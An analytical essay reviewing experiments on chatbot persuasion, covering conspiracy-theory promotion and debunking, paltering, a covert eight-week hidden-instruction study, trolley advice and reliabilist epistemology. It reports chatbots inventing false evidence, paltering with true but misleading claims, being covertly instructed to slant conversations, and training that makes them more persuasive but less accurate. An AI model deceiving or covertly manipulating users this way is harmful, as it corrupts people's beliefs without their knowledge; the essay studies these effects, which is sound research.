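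Some false claims also remained. At 12 claims per dialogue, a rate of 5.9 percent means about seven false claims for every ten promoting dialogues in Study 3, and one striking invention may be enough to change someone's mind. The experiment can't show how much of the 4.6 points came from paltering and how much from the false claims. To separate the two, researchers could remove every false claim from a set of promoting messages and show the edited messages to new participants.

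Checking claims one by one doesn't expose paltering, because each claim is true, and a reader who checks them may trust the chatbot more as a result. The missing context would help, but people can't easily search for something they don't know is missing. Whether paltering is also manipulation depends on which account of manipulation one accepts.

Chatbots may also palter without being told to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examined how people's choices in a marketplace task varied with the kinds of misleading language their AI assistant used. Before the assistant was trained on human feedback, paltering and unverified claims were about equally harmful. After the training, the harm associated with paltering had nearly doubled (from −0.49 to −0.89 on the researchers' measure of how well users did), making it the most harmful technique tested. This is a correlation from a shopping-like setting,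 but it gives some reason to think that training a chatbot to please people can also make its selective use of true statements more harmful.

### Which models agree to mislead

When a chatbot instructed to promote a conspiracy theory fails to persuade, either its arguments didn't work or it never made them. To check which, Costello and colleagues used an automated evaluator that judges whether a chatbot's first substantive message tries to persuade the user in the assigned direction. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) developed the evaluator in *It's the Thought that Counts* to measure attempts at persuasion, whether or not they succeed. In their own tests, they had models argue with GPT-4o, which played a sceptical user. Most models were willing to argue for conspiracy theories, though Claude 3.5 Haiku, two OpenAI reasoning models and a small model from Meta refused to argue for some of them.

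The evaluator agreed with the majority verdict of three human raters in 84 percent of cases. The raters also disagreed among themselves, since indirect attempts at persuasion can be hard to recognise. Their sample included no conversations about conspiracy theories, so the evaluator's accuracy on that subject is less certain. This uncertainty matters little for a rate of 97 percent, but it could matter more when a chatbot drifts from one side to the other.

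In Study 4, Costello and colleagues tested four newer models, from different developers, on the remaining 1,272 participants. Three promoted conspiracy theories effectively. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories it was instructed to promote, and belief fell by 14.0 points, about as much as it usually does after a debunking dialogue.

GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 come from the same company, so the difference between them suggests a developer can greatly reduce this kind of misuse without adding a truth constraint. But a model could avoid this misuse without being trained to recognise the truth. If it argued against every conspiracy theory, it would mislead a user who was unsure about a real one, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments. Only about 2 percent of the theories in these studies scored as true, so averages can't show how GPT-5.2 treats real conspiracies.

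Newer models don't always refuse more often than older ones. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) retested recent models for *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, such as support for violent radicalisation, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request. These positions are much more dangerous than most conspiracy theories, so a model that refuses to argue for them might still argue that the moon landings were faked.

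Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to restrict because the developer no longer controls how people use them. For a five-week course project that ended in early 2026, Begmuratov asked four of them to argue for 100 conspiracy theories, and they complied 85 to 100 percent of the time. The smaller models' safety training also worked less well in Uzbek, a language with little training text. Refusals by the most popular chatbots would protect their ordinary users, but someone running a covert campaign could choose another model.

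All these tests concern chatbots instructed to persuade. People who ask a popular chatbot about a false story seem to get better answers. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, put questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia to popular chatbots and search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than the search engines to repeat them uncritically, though the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. GPT-4o's promotion of conspiracy theories under instruction in Study 2 is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary user would hear, unless the operator has told the chatbot which side to argue.

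### Correcting the false claims

In Study 1, the corrective conversation lowered belief by 19.2 points from its level after the promoting dialogue, to 5.8 points below where it had been at the start of the experiment. In Study 2, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. Costello and colleagues conclude that the correction more than undid the effect of the promoting dialogue.

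The starting rating is a generous standard, however, because the corrective conversation was a kind of debunking, and debunking dialogues lowered belief well below that rating. In Study 1, people who had only a debunking dialogue ended 12.1 points below their first rating, while people who were misled and then corrected ended 5.8 points below. In Study 2, the figures were 12.9 and 3.2. People who first heard the case for the theory therefore ended roughly 6 to 10 points more inclined to believe it than people who heard only the case against.

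This gap may be an effect of the promoting dialogue that the correction didn't remove. But the two conversations also differed in other ways. The corrective one focused on the first chatbot's false claims, participants could end it after a single message, and it came at the end of a long survey. A fairer test would give some people the debunking dialogue first and the promoting dialogue second, to see whether the argument people hear last always has the greater effect.

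The correction also had advantages it would rarely have outside the experiment. Before it began, the researchers told participants that some of the chatbot's statements had been false and checked that they understood this. The second chatbot had access to the whole first conversation, so it could rebut the specific claims made there. The correction also came within minutes, before participants had repeated the claims to anyone or formed further beliefs based on them. People misled by a chatbot at home might never learn that it had made false claims, and even if they did, they would normally not learn which claims were false.

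Participants may also have lowered their ratings because they were annoyed at being deceived, or because the researchers had just made the right answer clear. Either would explain some of the fall below the starting point. Asking participants again a few weeks later would help test these explanations and show whether people returned to the false claims after forgetting the correction.

For good ethical reasons, the researchers corrected every participant, so nobody knows how long the increase in belief from a promoting dialogue would last. The effects of debunking dialogues about events years in the past have lasted weeks or months, but those participants could find support for their new view in almost any newspaper or encyclopedia. Someone newly persuaded of a conspiracy theory would meet more contradiction, unless they went looking for other believers.

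### What people would post

In Study 4, participants wrote a public social media post about their theory before the conversation and another afterwards, and said how likely they would be to share each one. Debunking dialogues shifted the posts substantially toward the chatbot's position. Promoting dialogues had little effect on the posts, even though the chatbot could either raise or lower belief in the theory.

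Concern for reputation probably explains some of this. Costello and colleagues cite research in which people avoided sharing false news because it would damage their reputation. Someone whose belief has risen from 55 to 67 still has considerable doubts and may not want to defend the theory in front of friends and colleagues. Expressing doubt about a conspiracy theory in public is less embarrassing, so a smaller change in belief may be enough to change what a person is willing to write.

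If people behave this way outside experiments, a chatbot that promotes a conspiracy theory would mislead the people who talk to it but lead few of them to spread the theory. Debunking could also reach people outside the conversation. But participants wrote mock posts that nobody else would see. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people's stated willingness to share political articles in surveys partly matches what they share on Twitter, but this may not hold for posts written on request. Participants also didn't have the audience a committed believer might have, in front of whom doubting the theory could be embarrassing.

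### How people rated the chatbots

Participants in Study 1 rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger than the debunking chatbot's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and said it told them more that was new to them (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10). They also found it more collaborative but no less biased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of dialogue, slightly more after the promoting ones (0.52 points against 0.37 on a seven-point scale). The ratings in Study 2 followed the same pattern, but the difference in trust was no longer significant.

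The July 2026 version of the paper is inconsistent about which chatbot had the larger effect. In its abstract and discussion, it is also the promoting chatbot, but in one sentence about the combined data, it is the debunking chatbot. The separate results for the first two studies are a better guide because they are more detailed, but they apply only to the chatbots tested in those studies.

One fairly simple explanation for those results is that participants took agreement and novelty as signs of quality, though neither makes an argument better. The researchers had chosen people who partly believed the theory they discussed, so a chatbot that promoted it was partly agreeing with them. Most people have also heard the official explanation of a well-known event, whereas any evidence the chatbot invented would be new to them.

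### Who was most easily moved

Debunking worked least well on people with a strong general tendency to believe in conspiracies. In all three studies in the earlier version of the paper, this tendency made debunking less effective relative to promoting. Before the conversation, Costello and colleagues measured the tendency using 15 general statements about secret plots, so the result concerns people's wider outlook and not just their opinion of one theory. In the 2024 experiment, debunking also had less effect on people who believed nearly everything on a list of conspiracy theories.

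So although the two kinds of dialogue are equally effective on average, they are not for a person like this. A promoting chatbot would have an advantage with people who already believe the most, and a debunking chatbot with those who believe the least. Both kinds also slightly changed belief in theories that participants had not discussed, which could push someone further into either group, although this result too was exploratory.

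Trust in AI did not consistently predict who changed their mind, whereas in the debunking experiments with committed believers, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Political views mattered in Study 1 but not in Studies 2 and 3, so the Study 1 result may have been due to chance. The effects varied between theories, but both promoting and debunking worked on a wide range of them. No group appears to have been unaffected, though the sample came from paid survey panels, which might not include people who refuse to argue with a chatbot.

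### Whether truth has an advantage

Costello and colleagues found no consistent sign that a chatbot free to lie persuades people of the truth more easily than of falsehoods. Demand effects don't seem to explain this. People who merely moved their ratings towards whatever the chatbot had argued would have produced equal changes in both directions, but they should also have moved just as far under the truth constraint, at least when the chatbot kept to its side. Participants seem to have moved less under that constraint. Demand effects should also have led participants to change their posts in both directions, and they didn't.

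The lack of a control conversation in Study 1 is a serious problem because even a small drift in belief could change how the two effects compare. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who chatted about something unrelated. If belief in Study 1 would have fallen by the same amount anyway, the promoting dialogue raised it by 15.0 points and the debunking dialogue lowered it by only 10.7, a statistically significant difference. An upward drift would instead favour debunking. The drift was probably smaller in Study 1, because the participants in *Just the Facts* had started with high ratings, which tend to fall when people answer again. Still, showing that the two effects are equal requires a more reliable baseline than showing that both exist.

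The result also applies only to people who were undecided. Someone who firmly rejects the idea that the Earth is flat may be much harder to persuade than someone who wonders about it, and most conspiracy theories are rejected by many more people than are undecided about them. Choosing undecided people made the comparison fair, but the result doesn't show what would happen if everyone in a country had both conversations.

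The promoting and debunking chatbots also differed in more than the truth of their claims. The promoting chatbot had the advantages of novelty and agreement, yet it did no better than the debunking one. Truth may therefore have helped the debunking chatbot make up for lacking those advantages. To isolate the effect of truth, researchers would need to have chatbots argue both for and against many true and false conspiracy theories.

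*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to such a test by using quiz questions with known answers. Its first study had 888 quiz takers, who earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a persuader, either a paid human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a computer decided at random whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew the persuader's input might not be helpful.

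People working alone got 70.2 percent of the answers right. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points when Claude argued for the right answer and fell by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. In a second study, which included questions on conspiracy theories, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8.3 points when arguing for right answers and lowered it by 17.5 when arguing for wrong ones.

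Deception appears to have the larger effect, but there were more right answers for it to change than wrong answers for truthful arguments to correct. Without help, people got about 30 percent of the answers in the first study wrong. Claude's truthful arguments corrected about two-fifths of these errors, while its deceptive arguments changed only about a fifth of the answers that would have been right. For DeepSeek, the shares were about a third and just under a quarter. By this measure truthful arguments were more effective, though this may only be because people who would have answered correctly often knew the answer, while those who would have been wrong were often guessing.

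These quiz takers could lose money by believing a falsehood, so politeness is a poor explanation for the effect of deception. The share who followed Claude's wrong answers also fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each further question, while the share who followed its right answers did not fall significantly. After confidently rejecting one of Claude's wrong answers, people followed its advice less often in general. Participants in the conspiracy experiments had only one conversation before the correction, on a question whose answer most of them could not check, so they had little chance to learn that the chatbot was unreliable.

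## What the experiments share and where they differ

The table compares eight of the main experiments. Its last two rows come from a single experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla. Changes are in points out of 100 unless the table gives another unit.

| Experiment | What the chatbot was told to do | Did people know it was an AI, and its aim? | People | Change | Last rating | Behaviour measured? |
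|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley advice, Krügel and colleagues | Answer a question | Half knew; it had no aim | 767 | 38 percentage points between opposite advice from ChatGPT (push) | Same sitting | No |
| Trolley advice without arguments, Krügel and colleagues | Answer a question | Half knew; it had no aim | 1,269 | 54 percentage points without arguments, 43 with them (ChatGPT) | Same sitting | No |
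| Cases of misconduct, Teng and colleagues | Lower high ratings, raise low ones | Yes; no | 53 | 1.3 points stricter, 0.4 more lenient, on a 9-point scale | Two weeks | No |
| Users' own conflicts, Cheng and colleagues | Take the user's side or oppose it | Yes; no | 800 | 1.0 point between the two, on a 7-point scale | Same sitting | Intentions only |
| Debunking, 2024, Costello and colleagues | Argue against a theory | Yes; no | 2,044 after correction | Falls of 16.8 and 12.3, as first published | Two months | Intentions; a petition measure failed |
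| *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues | Argue against a theory, with or without facts | Yes; only one group | 2,193 | Fall of 10.9 with facts, 3.8 without | Same sitting | No |
| Promoting and debunking, Costello and colleagues | Argue for or against a theory | Yes; no | 3,996 | Rise of 13.6 or fall of 12.1 (first study) | Same sitting | Mock posts |
| Covert argument, Velez and colleagues | Slip in arguments against the user's view | Yes; no | 2,566 | 0.034 standard deviations | End of eight weeks | Use of the chatbot |
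| Open argument, Velez and colleagues | Argue against the user's view | Yes; easy to tell | 1,406 | 0.36 standard deviations | Same sitting | No |

The effect sizes are hard to compare because the questions differ. When people can only answer yes or no, a small shift in opinion changes the answer of anyone who was nearly undecided. A rating scale records the same shift as a small one. The open conversation in the last row, about a universal basic income, moved the average answer by 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to about 12 points out of 100, but it moved the share of people on the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points.

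The trolley figures also come from a yes-or-no question, and they compare people who received opposite advice. A 38-point gap therefore means that each piece of advice shifted answers by about 19 points on average. By this rough conversion, the trolley advice, the debunking dialogues and the political argument had effects of similar size.

### Knowing that the source is a machine

Telling people they are dealing with an AI gives them little protection against persuasion. In most of these experiments everyone knew, and many changed their minds anyway. Where researchers varied the label, it usually made no clear difference to the effect of trolley advice or, as Boissin and colleagues found, of debunking. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a similar result for written policy messages, such as those about letting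 colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved the views of more than 1,500 Americans by almost 10 points, whether the label named an AI or a human expert, and most participants believed the label. Ballot and colleagues did find an AI less persuasive than a supposed human, but it still lowered belief.

The label may fail for different reasons in different experiments. People discussing a conspiracy theory could consider the evidence itself, so it mattered less who supplied it. That can't explain the trolley results, where a verdict without reasons worked just as well as one with reasons. People judging the trolley problem may have cared little about the adviser's credentials.

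Learning about a chatbot's purpose or politics may help more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved a political chatbot's effect by showing people its instructions. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a chatbot was less persuasive to people who had come to see it as biased. In *Just the Facts*, however, telling people that the chatbot would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, although the study could have missed even a halving of the chatbot's effect. Perhaps people don't mind a chatbot trying to persuade them if it does so openly and doesn't seem to take a political side.

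### Why facts mattered in one case and not the other

Removing evidence and reasoning from a debunking dialogue cut its effect by about two-thirds, but removing the arguments from ChatGPT's advice on trolley problems did not detectably reduce that advice's effect.

The conspiracy experiments mostly used conversations and the trolley experiments used a short text, but that is probably not why their results differ. A single message had about 79 percent of the effect of a debunking dialogue, and a conversation without facts had little effect.

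The kind of question better explains the difference. A believer may not know whether burning jet fuel can weaken steel, whereas the trolley dilemma states all the relevant facts at the start. Facts also seem to matter in political choices, which involve values too. Costello and colleagues cite experiments on the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections in which chatbots were much less persuasive when they couldn't make factual claims. Arguments might therefore matter in moral cases that leave more facts open. The Hong Kong cases gave no motives or circumstances, but Teng and colleagues didn't test a chatbot that gave only a verdict, so their experiment can't show whether arguments mattered there.

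Whether people already have a settled view may also matter. Participants in *Just the Facts* rated their theory at about 81 on average and had just written down their reasons for believing it. Many trolley participants had probably never considered whether to push someone off a bridge, and people without a view don't have to give one up to adopt someone else's. Ikeda's Japanese participants, who resisted advice about pushing, fit this explanation better than the Americans, who also mostly dislike pushing but followed the advice.

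The existing experiments can't show whether the kind of question or the lack of a settled view matters more, because the people with firm beliefs were also the ones answering factual questions. Researchers could test this by giving undecided people a bare verdict on a conspiracy theory. If the verdict changed their views nearly as much as a full argument does, the lack of a settled view would be the better explanation.

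### Weaknesses in common

Most participants answer surveys for money, and they may be unusually willing to go along with an argument. Velez and colleagues tested single conversations about a basic income on two groups, which allows a rough check. Among 1,000 people from a paid panel, the conversation moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with another, compared with 0.36 among registered voters recruited by email. But the voters had answered a question about the policy every week for months, which may have made their opinions firmer, so recruitment may not explain the whole difference.

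Exclusions are a bigger problem in the trolley experiments, where Krügel and colleagues dropped people for answers they gave after reading the advice. The teams studying conspiracy beliefs also excluded many people, but mostly before the conversation. The first study in *Just the Facts* analysed 1,290 of the 3,988 people who entered, and the most common reason for exclusion was not describing a conspiracy belief. Exclusions before the conversation limit whom the results apply to but don't make the groups less comparable.

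Experimental groups can become less comparable when people drop out after being assigned. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, 47.5 percent of those assigned to the "expert" label did not finish, compared with 42.7 percent of those assigned to the "AI" label. The label still made no significant difference when the researchers assumed that nobody who left had changed their mind.

Demand effects are also a bigger worry for the trolley advice. In *Just the Facts*, participants whose chatbot argued without facts could presumably guess what the researchers hoped for as easily as the other participants could, yet their belief fell only about a third as far. The trolley experiments provide no such evidence against demand effects, because a bare verdict worked as well as a full argument.

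Few teams checked whether the changes lasted, and the longest follow-up in the table is two months. Velez and colleagues planned another survey four weeks after their experiment but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, they can't say how long the much larger effect of the open conversation lasted.

There is even less evidence about behaviour. None of the experiments in the table recorded whether people later acted on a changed moral judgement or conspiracy belief, and stated intentions can differ from beliefs. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, belief in conspiracy theories rose by 23.2 points when Claude Opus 4.6 promoted them, but the share of participants who said they would post in support of their theory rose by 8.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

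Developers have since replaced many of the models tested, so the results may understate what newer models can do. GPT-4o moved belief in conspiracy theories by 12 to 14 points in either direction when it was free to invent evidence. Under similar instructions, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 moved it by 16 to 25 points. Those models also wrote about twice as much, and the researchers recruited their participants separately, so better arguments may not fully explain the larger effect. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven recent models in experiments with 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

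### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot can persuade only people who come across its arguments. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most of the experiments above guaranteed the first step by paying people to read the advice or have the conversation. Velez and colleagues tested both steps by building a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and paying people to use it for their own tasks and questions.

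The researchers recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to the service. In August 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. In the covert group of 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against each person's view of a universal basic income. It was supposed to do this only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other two groups used the chatbot without this instruction. Everyone could earn $4 a week by having at least ten conversations.

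After eight weeks, one of the other groups, with 632 people, had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. Everyone else had a conversation about autumn.

The researchers chose a topic that should have favoured covert persuasion. They expected many Americans to have no firm opinion about a basic income, and the subject fits easily into conversations about work or money. But if support for a payment of $1,500 a month is counted as a vote for it, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by only about 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

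### Why one open conversation did more

Many people in the covert group never saw the arguments. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned a basic income to only a third of them. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggestions for economic topics to everyone's service, and by the end the share had reached 60 percent. The chatbot still raised the policy in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

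This accounts for only part of the gap. For people who received at least one argument because of the hidden instruction, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, twice the overall effect but only about a fifth of the open conversation's. More exposure didn't seem to increase the effect. The third of people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but their opinions moved no further.

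The arguments were also much weaker. The sentences naming the policy totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations, and they appeared in the middle of a discussion about something else.

Secrecy was probably not the main obstacle. In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was told either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations more, and the difference was still 0.10 three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore have a larger effect when people are discussing the subject it concerns.

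The timing of the questions favoured the open conversation. People answered the same three questions immediately before and after it, so the second time the arguments were fresh and the hoped-for answer was easy to guess, whereas someone in the covert group might have read the last argument weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for an argument in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations. This suggests that some of the effect fades quickly, although the researchers had not planned this analysis and these people may differ from the rest in other ways. Part of the 21-point shift might also have faded within days, and part may have been a demand effect, in which people give the answer they think the researchers want.

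A company could try to close the gap by making its chatbot raise the subject more often or argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. They still sent about as many messages as the others. Velez and colleagues did not test a model trained to be persuasive, which might do better.

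### Which effects are likely to carry over

The covert result applies best to a company that adds its own opinions to conversations about other things. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they treated a friend badly has raised the subject themselves and will probably read the whole answer. This situation is much closer to the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, so the effects of an agreeing chatbot seem more likely to occur in daily life.

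Conversations about voting are much rarer. According to figures from Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite, elections or voting came up in about 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 percent.

Regular users may also respond differently from survey participants. Costello and colleagues pooled their four studies and found that frequent AI users changed their beliefs less than others, while people who trusted AI changed them more. Frequent users may have learned to be wary, or may have been harder to persuade from the start.

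Debunking dialogues have the opposite problem from covert persuasion. They contain plenty of argument, but believers have to agree to take part.

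## How reliable beliefs formed in conversation with a chatbot are

The experiments show how far chatbots change people's beliefs, but a changed belief may be better or worse founded than the old one. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed judging beliefs by how they are formed. He contrasted wishful thinking and guesswork, which often lead to error, with eyesight and memory, which mostly lead to truth. He concluded that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, a view called reliabilism.

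Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified in believing it's a mountain goat than someone who glimpsed it from far off, because beliefs formed from a close look are wrong less often. The process that forms a belief doesn't have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman thought our ordinary idea of justification was too vague to say exactly how reliable the process must be.

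Reliabilists think people can have justified beliefs without being able to say why. On their view, someone who learned Lincoln's birth year from a good source but has forgotten the source still has a justified belief. Internalists disagree, because they think a justified believer must have access to the reasons. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper that defends internalism, argues that chatbots increasingly meet the reliabilist standard for knowledge but not the internalist one. A user can end up in the opposite position after a chatbot promotes a conspiracy theory, because the user can then list many reasons for believing it even though the process that supplied them was unreliable.

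### What counts as the process

Goldman meant a type of process, since only a type can be right 80 percent of the time. The most useful type to assess here is the model together with its operator's instructions. A single conversation is too narrow, because it happens once and its conclusion is either true or false. "Talking to GPT-4o" is too broad, because the same model argued for conspiracy theories under one set of instructions and against them under another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, across all or many uses of a method, from local reliability, in situations close to the one in question. A chatbot can be reliable globally and still mislead everyone who uses it through one particular website.

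Goldman, with some hesitation, counted only what happens inside the believer's head as part of the process that forms a belief. Here, that process would be something like accepting a conclusion because a fluent speaker has backed it with many specific claims. For reasoning, he required only conditional reliability, meaning that it mostly reaches true conclusions when it starts from true beliefs. A listener could meet this standard and still go wrong because the chatbot's claims were false. Paltering is harder to judge by this standard, because a listener who starts only from true claims can still reach a false conclusion if the chatbot has left out other relevant facts.

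Goldman also considered measuring reliability only in surroundings that nobody has arranged to match or contradict people's beliefs. If a chatbot instructed to mislead counts as such an arrangement, its users could be justified in believing a falsehood, because their way of judging arguments is reliable enough in other settings. That seems fair to the users, who may have done nothing foolish, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to rely on a chatbot.

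Even if a chatbot is reliable, the beliefs people form by talking to it may not be justified. *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz, 2006) discusses the objection that a clairvoyant's beliefs seem unjustified even if clairvoyance happens to be reliable. Someone is in a similar position if their chatbot happens to have honest instructions but they would have believed a dishonest one just as readily.

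### How often a chatbot must argue for the truth

Suppose that people discuss only false conspiracy theories, and that a chatbot argues against the theory in a share *q* of conversations and for it in the rest. In the second study by Costello and colleagues, standard GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points when debunking and raised it by 11.9 when promoting. The average movement towards the truth would be:

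- 12.9*q* − 11.9(1 − *q*)

On average, belief moves towards the truth when *q* is greater than 11.9 ÷ (12.9 + 11.9), or about 0.48. If 60 of every 100 conversations were debunking dialogues, the average movement towards the truth would be 3.0 points. With the truth constraint, the same mix would move belief by 4.8 points, and the threshold would fall to about 0.29. The table gives the same calculation for three newer models.

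| Model and instructions | Fall after debunking | Rise after promoting | Threshold for *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, free to invent evidence | 12.9 | 11.9 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, with truth constraint | 11.0 | 4.6 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free to invent evidence | 17.1 | 23.2 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4, free to invent evidence | 18.5 | 20.9 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, free to invent evidence | 25.3 | 16.1 | 0.39 |

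GPT-5.2 has no threshold, because belief in the theory fell even when the researchers told the model to promote it. The other thresholds are uncertain. Judging by the published confidence intervals, GPT-4o's threshold could be from about 0.43 to 0.53 without the truth constraint and from 0.19 to 0.40 with it.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Every theory is false, which was nearly the case in the experiments.
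- The same kinds of people have both kinds of conversation, and all of them start out undecided. In ordinary life, people may choose a chatbot that shares their leanings.
- A fall from 60 to 50 is worth as much as one from 30 to 20.
- Belief would not have changed without the conversation, and both effects last equally long, which no experiment has tested.

A chatbot can pass the threshold and still be unreliable. With the truth constraint and *q* at 0.5, average belief would move 3.2 points towards the truth, but half of the users would have heard a case for something false. The average improves only because debunking has the larger effect. In reliabilism, a process's reliability depends on how often it leads to truth, and few people would call a method reliable if it pushed them the wrong way half the time. For someone who has a single conversation, *q* is a better guide than the average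 movement.

Nobody has measured *q* for the chatbots people use every day. It is probably high for popular ones, which mostly debunked foreign propaganda when NPR and NewsGuard tested them. But an operator can change *q* without users knowing.

### Reasons that people can't check in time

There are several reasons to trust beliefs formed in a debunking dialogue. Most of the effect disappears when the chatbot gives no evidence or reasoning, so people are responding mainly to things that bear on whether the theory is true. Nearly all the claims a fact-checker examined in the 2024 dialogues were accurate. People can also check the chatbot's stated reasons later, which they couldn't do with a hunch. Corrections also worked when a chatbot had misled people.

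Most people can't check a chatbot's claims while they are talking to it. Costello and colleagues write that listeners "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation", so claims that merely look like facts can persuade them too. When promoting conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 40.7 percent of the time and Grok 4 did so 82.1 percent of the time, yet Grok raised belief almost as much as Claude did. If listeners could recognise false claims, they should have found Grok much less convincing. People who trusted AI more were also easier to persuade both towards and away from conspiracy beliefs, so their trust didn't depend on whether the chatbot deserved it.

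The debunking chatbot's instructions also fix its conclusion in advance. It is supposed to argue against a theory whether or not the theory is true, so its doing so is no evidence that the theory is false. A defence lawyer's belief in the client's innocence is no evidence for the same reason. The quality of the case can still be evidence, since some clients are much easier to defend than others. With the truth constraint, GPT-4o was less successful at promoting theories that were nearly all false, and it sometimes argued against them instead. The strength of an honest case therefore seems to depend partly on the facts. But a listener can learn from the strength of a case only if they know that the chatbot has to be honest, because invented evidence can make any case look strong.

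### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Trying to make a chatbot more persuasive can make it less reliable, even if its operator doesn't want to deceive anyone. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with LLMs about political issues. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 issues and gave them strategies such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or providing information. An LLM that could search the web then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

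Telling the model to provide information moved opinion most, by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to provide information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies.

Some kinds of training also made chatbots more persuasive but less accurate. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would be most persuasive, and then had the chatbot send that one. Among the open models they tested, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o about seven months apart, and the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims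 was 12.5 percentage points lower.

The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Such a chatbot would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7 percent (six or seven claims) would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the experiments made 5.6 claims, of which 16 percent (about one claim) were inaccurate.

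Inaccurate claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of asking a model for many facts, perhaps because it runs out of relevant ones that are accurate. If so, operators could reduce inaccuracy without making the chatbot less persuasive. In the same study, training models to imitate earlier successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, with no significant change in persuasion.

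In the experiments on conspiracy theories, by contrast, requiring the chatbot to be accurate made it much less effective at promoting them. The subject may explain the difference, since true statements can support either side of most political issues, but few support a false conspiracy theory.

### Judging each conspiracy theory on its evidence

Particularists think that each conspiracy theory must be judged on its own evidence, so they would object to a chatbot instructed to argue against whatever theory the user names. Dentith (2023) writes in *Some Conspiracy Theories* that most philosophers who work on the subject agree that conspiracy theories are not inherently wrong, though recent work has challenged that consensus. In *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism*, Basham complains that generalism, the view particularists oppose, "tells us what to think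 before we’ve thought about it". The operator of a debunking chatbot does much the same by deciding the answer before the conversation begins.

A generalist can reply that nearly all the theories people named in the experiments were false, so a chatbot that argues against every theory will usually be right. But it will argue just as skilfully against someone who has noticed a real conspiracy. Those rare cases can matter a great deal, as Watergate did, and the early evidence may be only a few odd details and an official denial.

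Another reply is that the instruction is general, but the chatbot still has to answer the particular evidence each person gives. Carnegie Mellon University, where Costello works, says the chatbot explains why a theory is improbable or untrue unless the claim is "provably true". That exception would not have protected an early believer in Watergate, who couldn't yet prove it. The instructions in the 2024 experiment didn't contain the exception.

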